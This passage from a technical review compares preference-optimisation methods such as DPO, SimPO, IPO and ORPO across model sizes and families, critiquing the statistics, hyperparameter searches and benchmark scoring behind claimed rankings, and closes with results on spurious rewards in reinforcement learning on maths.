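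At 405B, DPO raised the average of ten scores from 77.5 to 79.6, and about nine tenths of that rise came from AlpacaEval. The other nine scores rose by an average of 0.3 points. Instruction following on IFEval improved by 2.6 points, but safety fell by 2.2 and MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 3.5. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error from sampling problems is about 1 point for this difference if the two scores are treated as independent. The fall is therefore probably real. Lambert and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, and the MATH score recovered to 67.3%, above the 63.4% after SFT.

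The full recipe gave similar results at three sizes. On average, its models beat Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama models by 2.2 points at 8B, 2.1 at 70B and 1.7 at 405B. These leads combine the effects of the SFT data, DPO and reinforcement learning, so they show that the recipe works across sizes but not how much DPO contributes.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tests whether DPO helps only because it gives the model more good answers to learn from. Its developers took answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the better ones and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the worse ones. Further SFT on the better answers alone lowered the model's scores on every task, while DPO on the pairs produced strong gains in maths and coding. The contrast between the answers was evidently useful even though imitating the better ones no longer helped. The developers also applied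 the same reinforcement learning to the 7B Olmo 3 model after SFT alone and after SFT plus DPO. The version with DPO consistently finished ahead, although the other came close on tasks such as the AIME 2025 maths competition.

Two early RLHF papers also compared sizes. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF made small models worse on standard tests but made models of 13 and 52 billion parameters slightly better. The fall in MATH at 405B suggests that large models can have such losses too.

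Models of different sizes and families may need different settings to gain from preference optimisation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than an earlier recipe had used for Llama 3.1, and that the 32B model was tuned separately from the 7B and 13B models.

### Eight methods on two sizes of Llama

Gorbatovski and colleagues designed their study to compare methods fairly. They trained every model with SFT on UltraChat, then with preference optimisation on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used the two-stage versions of ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) and added a β to both losses. They searched at least six values of β for each method, usually with three or four learning rates. The study took about 651 GPU-days.

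Four of the eight losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, are pairwise. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise, which means they treat each answer's score separately. The next table shows the pairwise group's average lead.

| Measure | Lead at 3B | p-value at 3B | Lead at 8B | p-value at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
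| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (1–10 scale) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

On the 3B model, the eight length-controlled win rates all lay between 10.3% and 11.4%, a range of about one and a half standard errors. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods scored 26.8% to 28.3% and the pointwise methods 20.8% to 23.2%. The differences within the pairwise group are small enough to be noise. ORPO had the highest score in that group, but its three best configurations averaged 25.7%, the group's lowest average.

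The smallest p-value that the permutation test on these two groups can give is 0.014 (1/70), so it would be the same whether the gap was 0.1 points or 10. The p-value also reached this minimum on two of the four measures at 3B. The two sizes therefore differ mainly in how large the gap is.

Part of that difference may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. On Arena-Hard, IPO and SimPO averaged 6.6% at 3B, compared with 5.0% for NCA and Cal-DPO. At 8B the averages were 20.3% and 15.2%. The pairwise methods' odds of winning were therefore 36% higher at 3B and 43% higher at 8B, so their lead hardly changed. On length-controlled win rates, their lead in odds did grow, from 5% to 31%. Whether the pairwise advantage changes with model size thus depends on the benchmark and on how one measures the advantage.

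Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation for the gap at 8B. The published grids contain 67 configurations for the four pairwise methods and 112 for the four pointwise ones. SimPO had only seven, because the researchers fixed its learning rate and margin at values from earlier work. Each score is the best from its grid on the same benchmark, so selection inflates all of them, but the larger searches favoured the pointwise methods, which still scored lower. The gap also remains when each method's top three configurations are averaged, with the lowest pairwise average at 25.7% and the highest pointwise average at 22.8%.

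The study has no repeated runs of the same configuration, and its 3B and 8B models belong to different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size. The pairwise lead also depends on the earlier SFT. When the researchers repeated SFT on the 8B model with only 3% of the UltraChat data, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO. But they kept the settings that had worked best with the full data, so retuning might have restored the original order.

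### The check on maths problems

To see whether the pattern held without a judge, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked maths solutions, then tested the models on six sets of problems with checkable answers. Across the six sets, the pairwise methods averaged 29.7% at 7B and 32.3% at 14B, while the pointwise methods averaged 28.8% and 30.8%.

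The paper describes pairwise and pointwise methods as comparable at 7B and clearly separate at 14B. At 14B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. At 7B, SimPO fell below Cal-DPO and ASFT, but the same permutation test on the averages still gives a p-value of 3/70, or 0.043. As with Llama, the gap is wider for the larger model but also present for the smaller one.

A more direct test keeps the formula for an answer's score fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. ORPO and ASFT allow this comparison because both score an answer by its log-odds. ORPO's pairwise loss uses the difference between the two answers' scores, while ASFT's loss has a separate term for each. The researchers made two more pairs, one with the score from AlphaPO and one with the score from a version of DPO that uses a different divergence, forward KL. The table shows how many points the pairwise loss leads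 by, averaged over the six maths tests.

| Score in both losses | Lead at 7B | Lead at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 0.63 | 1.99 |
| AlphaPO | 0.23 | 2.35 |
| Forward KL | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The pairwise loss scored higher in all six comparisons, and its advantage grew with model size in all three rows. On Llama, pairwise ORPO beat pointwise ASFT on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 0.04 points at 3B and 7.43 at 8B. Although some of the gaps are tiny, their consistency is good evidence that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.7 points over four seeds for these averages. The seeds appear to control only how the finished models sample their answers, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

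### Task difficulty and model capacity

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that the gap depends on how hard the task is for the model, and that it should be widest at intermediate difficulty. Their argument starts from a property of the losses. A pairwise loss is unchanged if both answers to a prompt gain or lose the same amount of score, because the difference stays the same. A pointwise loss does change. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and β is 1, the two losses are

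$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Suppose a model gives the better answer a score of 3 and the worse one a score of 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If training lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss is still 0.13, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63 even though the model is no better at telling the answers apart.

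In real preference data, answers to some prompts score higher on average than answers to others. A pointwise loss rewards the model for removing these offsets, which leaves a model with limited capacity less room to learn to rank the difficult pairs. The pairwise losses should have an advantage only at intermediate difficulty, because a model can do little of either when the task is very hard and has capacity for both when it is easy.

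One experiment compared pairwise losses with another kind of loss on tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units. The researchers generated 2,000 prompts with two answers each and added the same bonus to both answers on half of the prompts. With one hidden unit, the two kinds of loss were hard to tell apart. With three, the pairwise losses ranked the answers more accurately, and with more than four, all the losses performed alike. Without the bonus, there was no difference at any size. The averages come from 1,000 runs each, so the effect in these networks is well established.

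The maths results at 14B fit this account, though the paper doesn't discuss the connection. The pairwise lead was 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 3.1 on AMC23, where models scored roughly 25% to 55%. It was 0.3 points on GSM8K, where they scored about 87%, and 0.3 points or less on the two AIME competitions, where they scored 1% or 2%. Scores that low leave little room for any gap, so the AIME results are weak support. GSM8K is more informative, because preference optimisation raised scores there by about 15 points and the two kinds of loss still scored almost the same.

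The account has no independent measure of difficulty. The same 3B Llama model showed no gap on summarising Reddit posts, where seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and only a small gap on UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the first task easy and the second hard, but they could have explained almost any pattern this way after seeing the results. A stronger test would define difficulty in advance, perhaps by the SFT model's score, and predict where the gap should close. If the account is right, the gap on UltraFeedback should shrink again for a large enough Llama model.

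### SimPO's reversal on GSM8K

Li reports a stronger effect of size. Li tested Qwen 2.5 Instruct models at four sizes, using preference pairs made from the models' own answers. SFT was one of the methods compared, not an earlier training stage. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent, and the 1.5B figures are the corrected averages over three seeds.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
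| Untrained Instruct model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. Li concludes that rankings invert with scale and recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with adapters. The settings, scoring rule, training method and number of runs all weaken this conclusion, which would otherwise mean that researchers could learn very little about large models from small ones.

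In SimPO's loss, the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ sets how far apart the two answers' average log-probabilities per token must be before a pair starts to count as well separated. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, a ratio of 5, while Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the advice of SimPO's developers and used a ratio of 0.5 on Llama. At a ratio of 0.5, the better answer's tokens must be about 1.6 times as probable on average as the worse one's, compared with 148 times at a ratio of 5, which is hardly achievable for two fluent answers.

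Li's settings make SimPO weight all training pairs almost equally. As a pair's gap grows from 0 to 1, its weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks badly. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for maths on Qwen 2.5, the best β at both sizes was 20, which is 200 times Li's value. Li's experiment shows how one unusual configuration of SimPO behaves at four sizes, and well-tuned SimPO could behave differently. Li also used one learning rate throughout, although Mahadik and colleagues found that the best rate for DPO tends to change with size.

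Li's main results count an answer only if it appears in the required format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a flexible rule that also accepts other formats, so the strict scores at 3B mostly reflect formatting. SFT and DPO appear to improve the model under the strict rule, but under the flexible rule, training lowered its score by about 20 points, to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO.

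The rule also decides who wins at 7B. The scores at 1.5B below come from the runs before Li corrected the seeds.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO fourth of five, so SimPO never overtakes DPO. This doesn't prove that DPO is better at arithmetic, because the flexible rule rejected some of SimPO's correct, properly formatted answers. SimPO scores 4.9 points lower under that rule than under strict matching, probably because the flexible rule picked up a different number from text after the final answer. If an answer counts as right when either rule accepts it, SimPO scores at least 85.8% and DPO at least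 85.0%, so they are about level. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference policy helps a model learn the format.

Li used full fine-tuning up to 3B but trained the 7B models with LoRA adapters, so the training method changed at the same point as the ranking. To separate these effects, Li also trained adapters at 3B and found almost the same scores as with full fine-tuning. Two of the three adapter scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, exactly match the full fine-tuning scores. This may be a coincidence, but two exact matches are surprising for runs that update different weights, so someone should check that the adapter runs really were separate. Li also had no full fine-tuning run at 7B, and the lack of difference at 3B, where formatting dominates the scores, is weak evidence of what adapters do at 7B.

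The sampler fault described earlier made the repeated 7B runs identical, so each 7B score effectively comes from a single run. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points. Without pairing scores by prompt, the standard error of this difference from prompt sampling is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.7. Pairing could make the lead significant for these two models if their scores had a correlation above about 0.5, but it would not remove variation between training runs. If that variation is as large at 7B as in the corrected 1.5B runs, the standard error rises to about 2.7 points, which is more than the lead.

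SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is much harder to explain by chance. The lead is about six standard errors when only variation across prompts is counted, and more than three after adding the same allowance for variation between training runs. But it shrinks to 0.7 points under flexible matching, so it could be largely a difference in formatting.

The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported. At 1.5B, SFT led DPO by 5.3 points in the corrected runs. At 7B, DPO led by 7.4 points under the strict rule and 4.7 under the flexible one. Even the 4.7-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors after allowing for variation between training runs. Size may be the cause, since the untrained 7B model already solved three quarters of the problems and probably had little to learn from imitating worked solutions. But Li used the same learning rate for adapters as for full fine-tuning, and adapters usually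 need a higher one, so SFT may have had too little effect at 7B.

Other results also don't support the idea that SimPO improves relative to other methods as models get larger. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, where SimPO scored 78.9% and DPO 83.0% at 7B, and 85.9% and 87.3% at 14B. SimPO came closer to DPO on this test, but on the average of all six maths tests it was 1.3 points behind at both sizes. Their models started from base versions and had different training data, so this isn't an exact replication of Li's experiment. In Li's study, SimPO had the lowest average on three general reasoning tests at both 1.5B and 7B, by less than a point.

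Li sensibly advises checking a method at the size where it will be used, and the switch between SFT and DPO gives that advice some support. The advice to prefer SimPO at 7B has much weaker support.

### Over-optimisation and the amount of data

Results at different sizes also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. As a model drifted further from its reference policy, its win rate rose and then fell, even though the training loss continued to improve. This is over-optimisation, in which a model improves on the training objective but gets worse at the task. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data.

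These models are old and small by current standards, but the pattern complicates any comparison across sizes. Suppose a small model reaches its best win rate after 300 steps with method A and 600 with method B, while a larger model takes 600 steps with A and 300 with B. Testing only at step 600 would make B look better on the small model and A look better on the large one, even if their best scores were equal at both sizes. Plotting win rate against drift for several checkpoints helps guard against this. Gorbatovski and colleagues made such plots from runs with different values of β, and at 8B the pairwise methods reached higher win rates. Li reports no such curves, so the 7B results could still have this problem.

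More recent work has looked at how the benefit grows with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a formula in which the achievable reward is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ measures how hard one optimises against them. If $K$ is already larger than $\log M$, more optimisation brings nothing and only more data can help, but it helps very slowly. Going from UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs to the 258,622 that Mahadik and colleagues used would raise this limit by about 6%.

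The paper tested the formula by using Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B to learn a reward from comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted better than three alternatives at every size, and explained at least 97% of the variation at the two larger sizes. However, the preferences in the experiments across sizes contained no noise, and the optimisation picked or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the reward. The result suggests that the same law describes preference data at several sizes, but it doesn't predict how much DPO will gain on a 70B model, or whether DPO will beat SimPO there.

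Papers on new methods often leave larger models to later work. *TUR-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that accounts for uncertainty and the structure of a model's reasoning, and tests it only on 7B and 8B models. The paper expects the method to carry over to larger models because its extra steps don't depend on the number of parameters. That is a reason to expect similar relative computational overhead at 70B, but it doesn't show how large the method's advantage would be there. The paper also says that testing at 13B to 70B and beyond will need new tuning.

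## What studies across model families have found

SimPO is the clearest example of a preference method claimed to have an advantage across model families. In its developers' tests, it beat DPO on every model, and a 2026 review recommends it as the default choice. Other groups have had mixed results, and much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each group tuned the competing methods.

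### SimPO's lead in its developers' experiments

Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024 and claimed that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They compared the two methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and later on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table shows SimPO's lead in percentage points and the SimPO settings they chose for each model. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

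| Starting model | Lead on AlpacaEval 2 | Lead on Arena-Hard | β | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 6.4 | 6.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 3.8 | 7.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

SimPO leads in all ten comparisons, which supports the claim that it has an advantage on every model tested. The evidence that it would lead on average across untested families is weaker. When its leads are averaged within each of the three families, the mean across families is 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 7.1. On Arena-Hard the mean is 3.3 points, and the interval runs from −3.5 to 10.2 because SimPO's lead almost disappears on Gemma.

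The table also shows that the SimPO procedure differed slightly from model to model. For example, the margin ratio γ/β required the better answer's tokens to be on average 2.2 times as probable as the worse answer's on Mistral 7B Base, but only 1.1 times on Mistral 7B Instruct. The results therefore support using SimPO and searching for the best settings for each model, but they don't show that one set of settings works everywhere.

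SimPO was also tuned over more settings than DPO in the original four-model comparison. Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, each with four learning rates. If settings made no difference and scores varied by 2 points between runs, picking the best of 48 runs instead of the best of 12 would add about 1.2 points. That is a quarter of SimPO's typical lead on AlpacaEval 2, so luck from the extra runs can't explain most of the lead, though a poor range of settings for DPO could explain more.

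### A recommendation based on one source

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, review more than 50 papers and conclude that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO". They recommend SimPO as the default for most people with moderate computing resources and reasonable preference data. The only source they cite for its advantage over DPO is the paper that introduced SimPO, so the review adds no independent evidence.

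Their table of results shouldn't count as a replication until someone can trace its scores to an experiment. For Llama 3 8B, it lists length-controlled win rates of 25.1% for DPO and 31.5% for SimPO, with no error bars or description of the training. The SimPO score also matches neither of Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 models, which reached 22.0% from the base version and 44.7% from the instruct version.

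Raheja and Pochhi attribute SimPO's success to its length normalisation, its target margin and the absence of a reference policy. These explanations are plausible, but results from Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that neither length normalisation nor the absence of a reference policy gives a large advantage by itself. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO, which has length normalisation and no reference policy, reached 28.3%, while IPO, which has a reference policy and no length normalisation, reached 28.2%.

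### SimPO and IPO on Mistral 7B

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their eight-method comparison on the base version of Mistral 7B. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score and IPO the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. These are the scores for the SFT model, those two pairwise methods, and two of the four pointwise ones:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
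|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| IPO | 24.5 | 21.8 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 23.1 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| NCA | 21.5 | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 22.5 | 18.4 | 12.7 |

SimPO's 6.4-point lead over IPO on Arena-Hard is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent and ignore variation between runs. The two methods are hard to tell apart on AlpacaEval 2. IPO leads by 1.5 points with length control, while SimPO leads by 1.5 points without it, where the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. SimPO's first place on Arena-Hard supports its developers' claim on that benchmark, but the tests together don't support a stable ranking.

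The advantage of pairwise over pointwise losses was the Llama result that carried over best. On Mistral, as on Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on all three measures. The size of the advantage depended on the benchmark. SimPO was only 0.6 points ahead of Cal-DPO on the length-controlled win rate but 9.6 points ahead on Arena-Hard.

The Mistral results also suggest why the two research groups disagree about SimPO. Both groups trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was similar in both sets of experiments, at 21.5% in Meng and colleagues' and 23.1% in the later ones, but IPO's was 11.8% in the first and 24.5% in the second. IPO went from almost 10 points behind SimPO to slightly ahead, although the later experiments started from a weaker SFT model.

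The two groups chose the same β and learning rate for SimPO, and similar margins, but they searched different ranges for IPO. The lowest $\tau$ that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, which gives a target gap of 50. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best result with 0.001, which gives a target gap of 500. Some training software averages IPO's log-ratios over tokens, so the two values may not be strictly comparable. Even so, a 13-point improvement is more likely to be because Meng and colleagues didn't try low enough values of $\tau$ than because of random variation.

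DPO may have had the same disadvantage. Meng and colleagues did not try β below 0.01, but the best values in the later study were 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral. On Llama 3 8B Base, DPO reached 18.2% in the original SimPO paper, 3.8 points behind SimPO. On Llama 3.1 8B with the wider search, it reached 26.8%, less than a point behind SimPO. The change of Llama release probably contributed, so a clean test would be to rerun Meng and colleagues' comparison with lower values of β for DPO.

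### SimPO against DPO in other families

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Llama and Qwen, and the next table shows their results. The maths score is an average over six tests.

| Model | Test | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.4 | 10.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 27.7 | +0.8 |
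| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths | 30.2 | 28.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Maths | 32.8 | 31.5 | −1.3 |

SimPO's lead changes sign, and its two positive values are within about one standard error of zero. At 14B, SimPO trailed DPO on maths, but about 70% of the deficit came from one of the six tests, Minerva, where it scored 18.2% and DPO scored 23.7%. On competition problems from MATH-500 and AMC23, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. Ahrabian and colleagues' large search on Phi-3 Medium also ended in a near tie.

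These results contradict the word "consistently" in the review, but SimPO was still close to DPO in most of these comparisons and had the highest Arena-Hard score of all eight methods on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who cares about prompts like those in Arena-Hard has some reason to try it.

Neither SimPO nor DPO had settings that worked across families. SimPO's best β was 1 on both Llama models, 2 on Mistral and 20 on both Qwen models. DPO's best β varied proportionally more, from 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.1 on Qwen 2.5 7B, although the change from chat to maths data may account for part of the difference. On Mistral, the best learning rate for both DPO and IPO was 3 × 10⁻⁷. Gorbatovski and colleagues had left this value out of both methods' Llama searches because lower rates seemed to hurt, so reusing those searches on Mistral would have missed the best configurations.

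### AlphaPO's gains outside its original models

AlphaPO, a 2025 variant of SimPO, has a similar history. Its developers reported gains over SimPO on the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, tuning the settings for each model. AlphaPO replaces SimPO's score for an answer with

$$r_\alpha = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - p^{-\alpha}\right)$$

where $p$ is the answer's length-normalised probability. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes $\beta\log p$, which is SimPO's score. A positive $\alpha$ makes the score more sensitive to changes in improbable answers. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, the score drops by $0.69\beta$ in SimPO and by $6\beta$ in AlphaPO with $\alpha$ at 2.

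AlphaPO has one more setting to tune than SimPO, so with a thorough search it should rarely do worse on the data used for tuning. A small gain over SimPO on each of several models is therefore weak evidence that AlphaPO's reward shape is better.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested AlphaPO's score without SimPO's margin on Qwen 2.5 maths models. It averaged 29.5% at 7B and 31.6% at 14B, ahead of SimPO by 0.5 and 0.1 points but behind DPO by 0.7 and 1.2. At 7B, the search covered about 81 configurations for AlphaPO and 24 for DPO, so a smaller search doesn't explain why AlphaPO trailed DPO. The test used a different model family and task from AlphaPO's original experiments, so it can't show which change removed the advantage.

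### ORPO's collapse on two small models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, a June 2026 comparison, found a much larger difference between families. It applied six methods to instruction-tuned versions of three small models, using low-rank adapters and UltraFeedback data. It reports these average MT-Bench ratings, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. PPO, like GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning.

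| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

ORPO lowered the rating by 4.2 points on Llama and 1.9 on Qwen, but made almost no difference on SmolLM. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the average of 80 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3. The choice of questions could easily explain any of the other differences from the starting models, but not ORPO's drops on Llama and Qwen.

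The researchers trained ORPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DPO, SimPO and KTO. With the AdamW optimiser, this moves the weights roughly ten times as far at each step. They report only one configuration per method and no repeated training runs, so their experiment can't separate the effect of ORPO's loss from that of its learning rate.

Other experiments suggest that the loss alone isn't the cause. Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the original ORPO loss, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through SFT. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 6.7% to 13.4%, which is well below DPO's 23.4% but not a collapse. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with ORPO, its win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.5%.

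The high learning rate may not be the whole explanation either. Adapters usually tolerate higher rates than full fine-tuning, and the same rate left SmolLM almost unchanged. The researchers used the TRL training library, where ORPO's "β" is λ, the weight of the preference term. They set it to 0.1, so most of the loss is ordinary SFT on the better answers, which should not ruin a model. Llama's ratings after ORPO were between 1.3 and 3.1 in all eight question categories, so another possible cause is a fault in the chat format or in how the model ends its answers.

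Reading a few answers would test for a format fault, and two extra runs per model would test the learning rate. If ORPO recovers at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and DPO collapses at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rate is the likely cause. Until these checks are done, the collapse is a reason for caution about reusing settings across families, but not evidence that ORPO is unsuitable for Llama.

The other five methods may also have received similar ratings because, at the settings used, they didn't train the models enough to make a difference. SimPO appears to have hardly changed the models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On Llama, it was right 84.4% of the time before SimPO and 84.6% afterwards. On Qwen, it was right 89.0% of the time before and 89.1% afterwards.

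### Effects of the starting checkpoint

A developer usually has to choose between several checkpoints of a model, such as the pretrained base, an SFT version and an instruct version. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and some of its variants from all three starting points on 13 benchmarks, and found that starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. But Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study used a fixed β and one model scale. If the ranking of methods changed between checkpoints, this could therefore be because the fixed β suited a method better from one checkpoint than from another.

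Meng and colleagues found a change of this kind between ORPO and DPO. On Arena-Hard, ORPO was 3.4 points behind DPO when both started from Mistral 7B Base with SFT, and 4.5 points ahead when both started from Mistral 7B Instruct. This swing of 7.9 points is about 2.6 standard errors if the scores are independent. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study includes many pairs of methods and a few large swings are likely by chance. The preference data also differed between the two starting models.

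Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same pretrained model and preference data but changed the training stages. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The original ASFT and ORPO losses both include an SFT term.

| Starting point | SFT term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | Yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT model | Yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT model | No | 24.1 | 16.4 |

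Adding an SFT stage didn't help ORPO or ASFT while the SFT term remained in the loss. Removing the term from the second stage raised ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. One likely reason is that the term keeps training the model to imitate the better answers after it has already learned to do so, which leaves less of each update for distinguishing them from the worse ones.

The gap between ORPO and ASFT grew from 0.3 points in the first row to 7.7 in the last. Researchers would have been right to call the methods equal in a pipeline that started from the base model, and right to call ORPO clearly better in one that used a separate SFT stage without the extra term.

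The amount of SFT matters less than whether the model has had any. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 examples. After SFT on 5% to 10% of the examples, the preference-trained models reached at least 95% of the win rate they had after SFT on all of them. DPO and IPO did better than the other methods when SFT data was very scarce, perhaps because their reference policy limited how far the model could drift.

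### Spurious rewards

The clearest example of a result tied to one model family is that training with random rewards worked on Qwen. That result comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, not preference optimisation, but researchers need to test both methods on more than one family.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared correct rewards with random ones and several other useless or misleading ones. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

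| What the program rewarded | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The rewards that worked on Qwen often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues think that training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of reasoning by writing code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers with code tend to be more accurate, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. A model that rarely writes useful code in its reasoning doesn't have this habit for training to strengthen.

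Shao and colleagues also suggested how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Their algorithm, GRPO, stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by the same fraction. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.02 is 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its upward updates are never blocked. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limits block some of the downward pushes on common tokens and none of the upward ones, so common tokens become more common. When they disabled the limits, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

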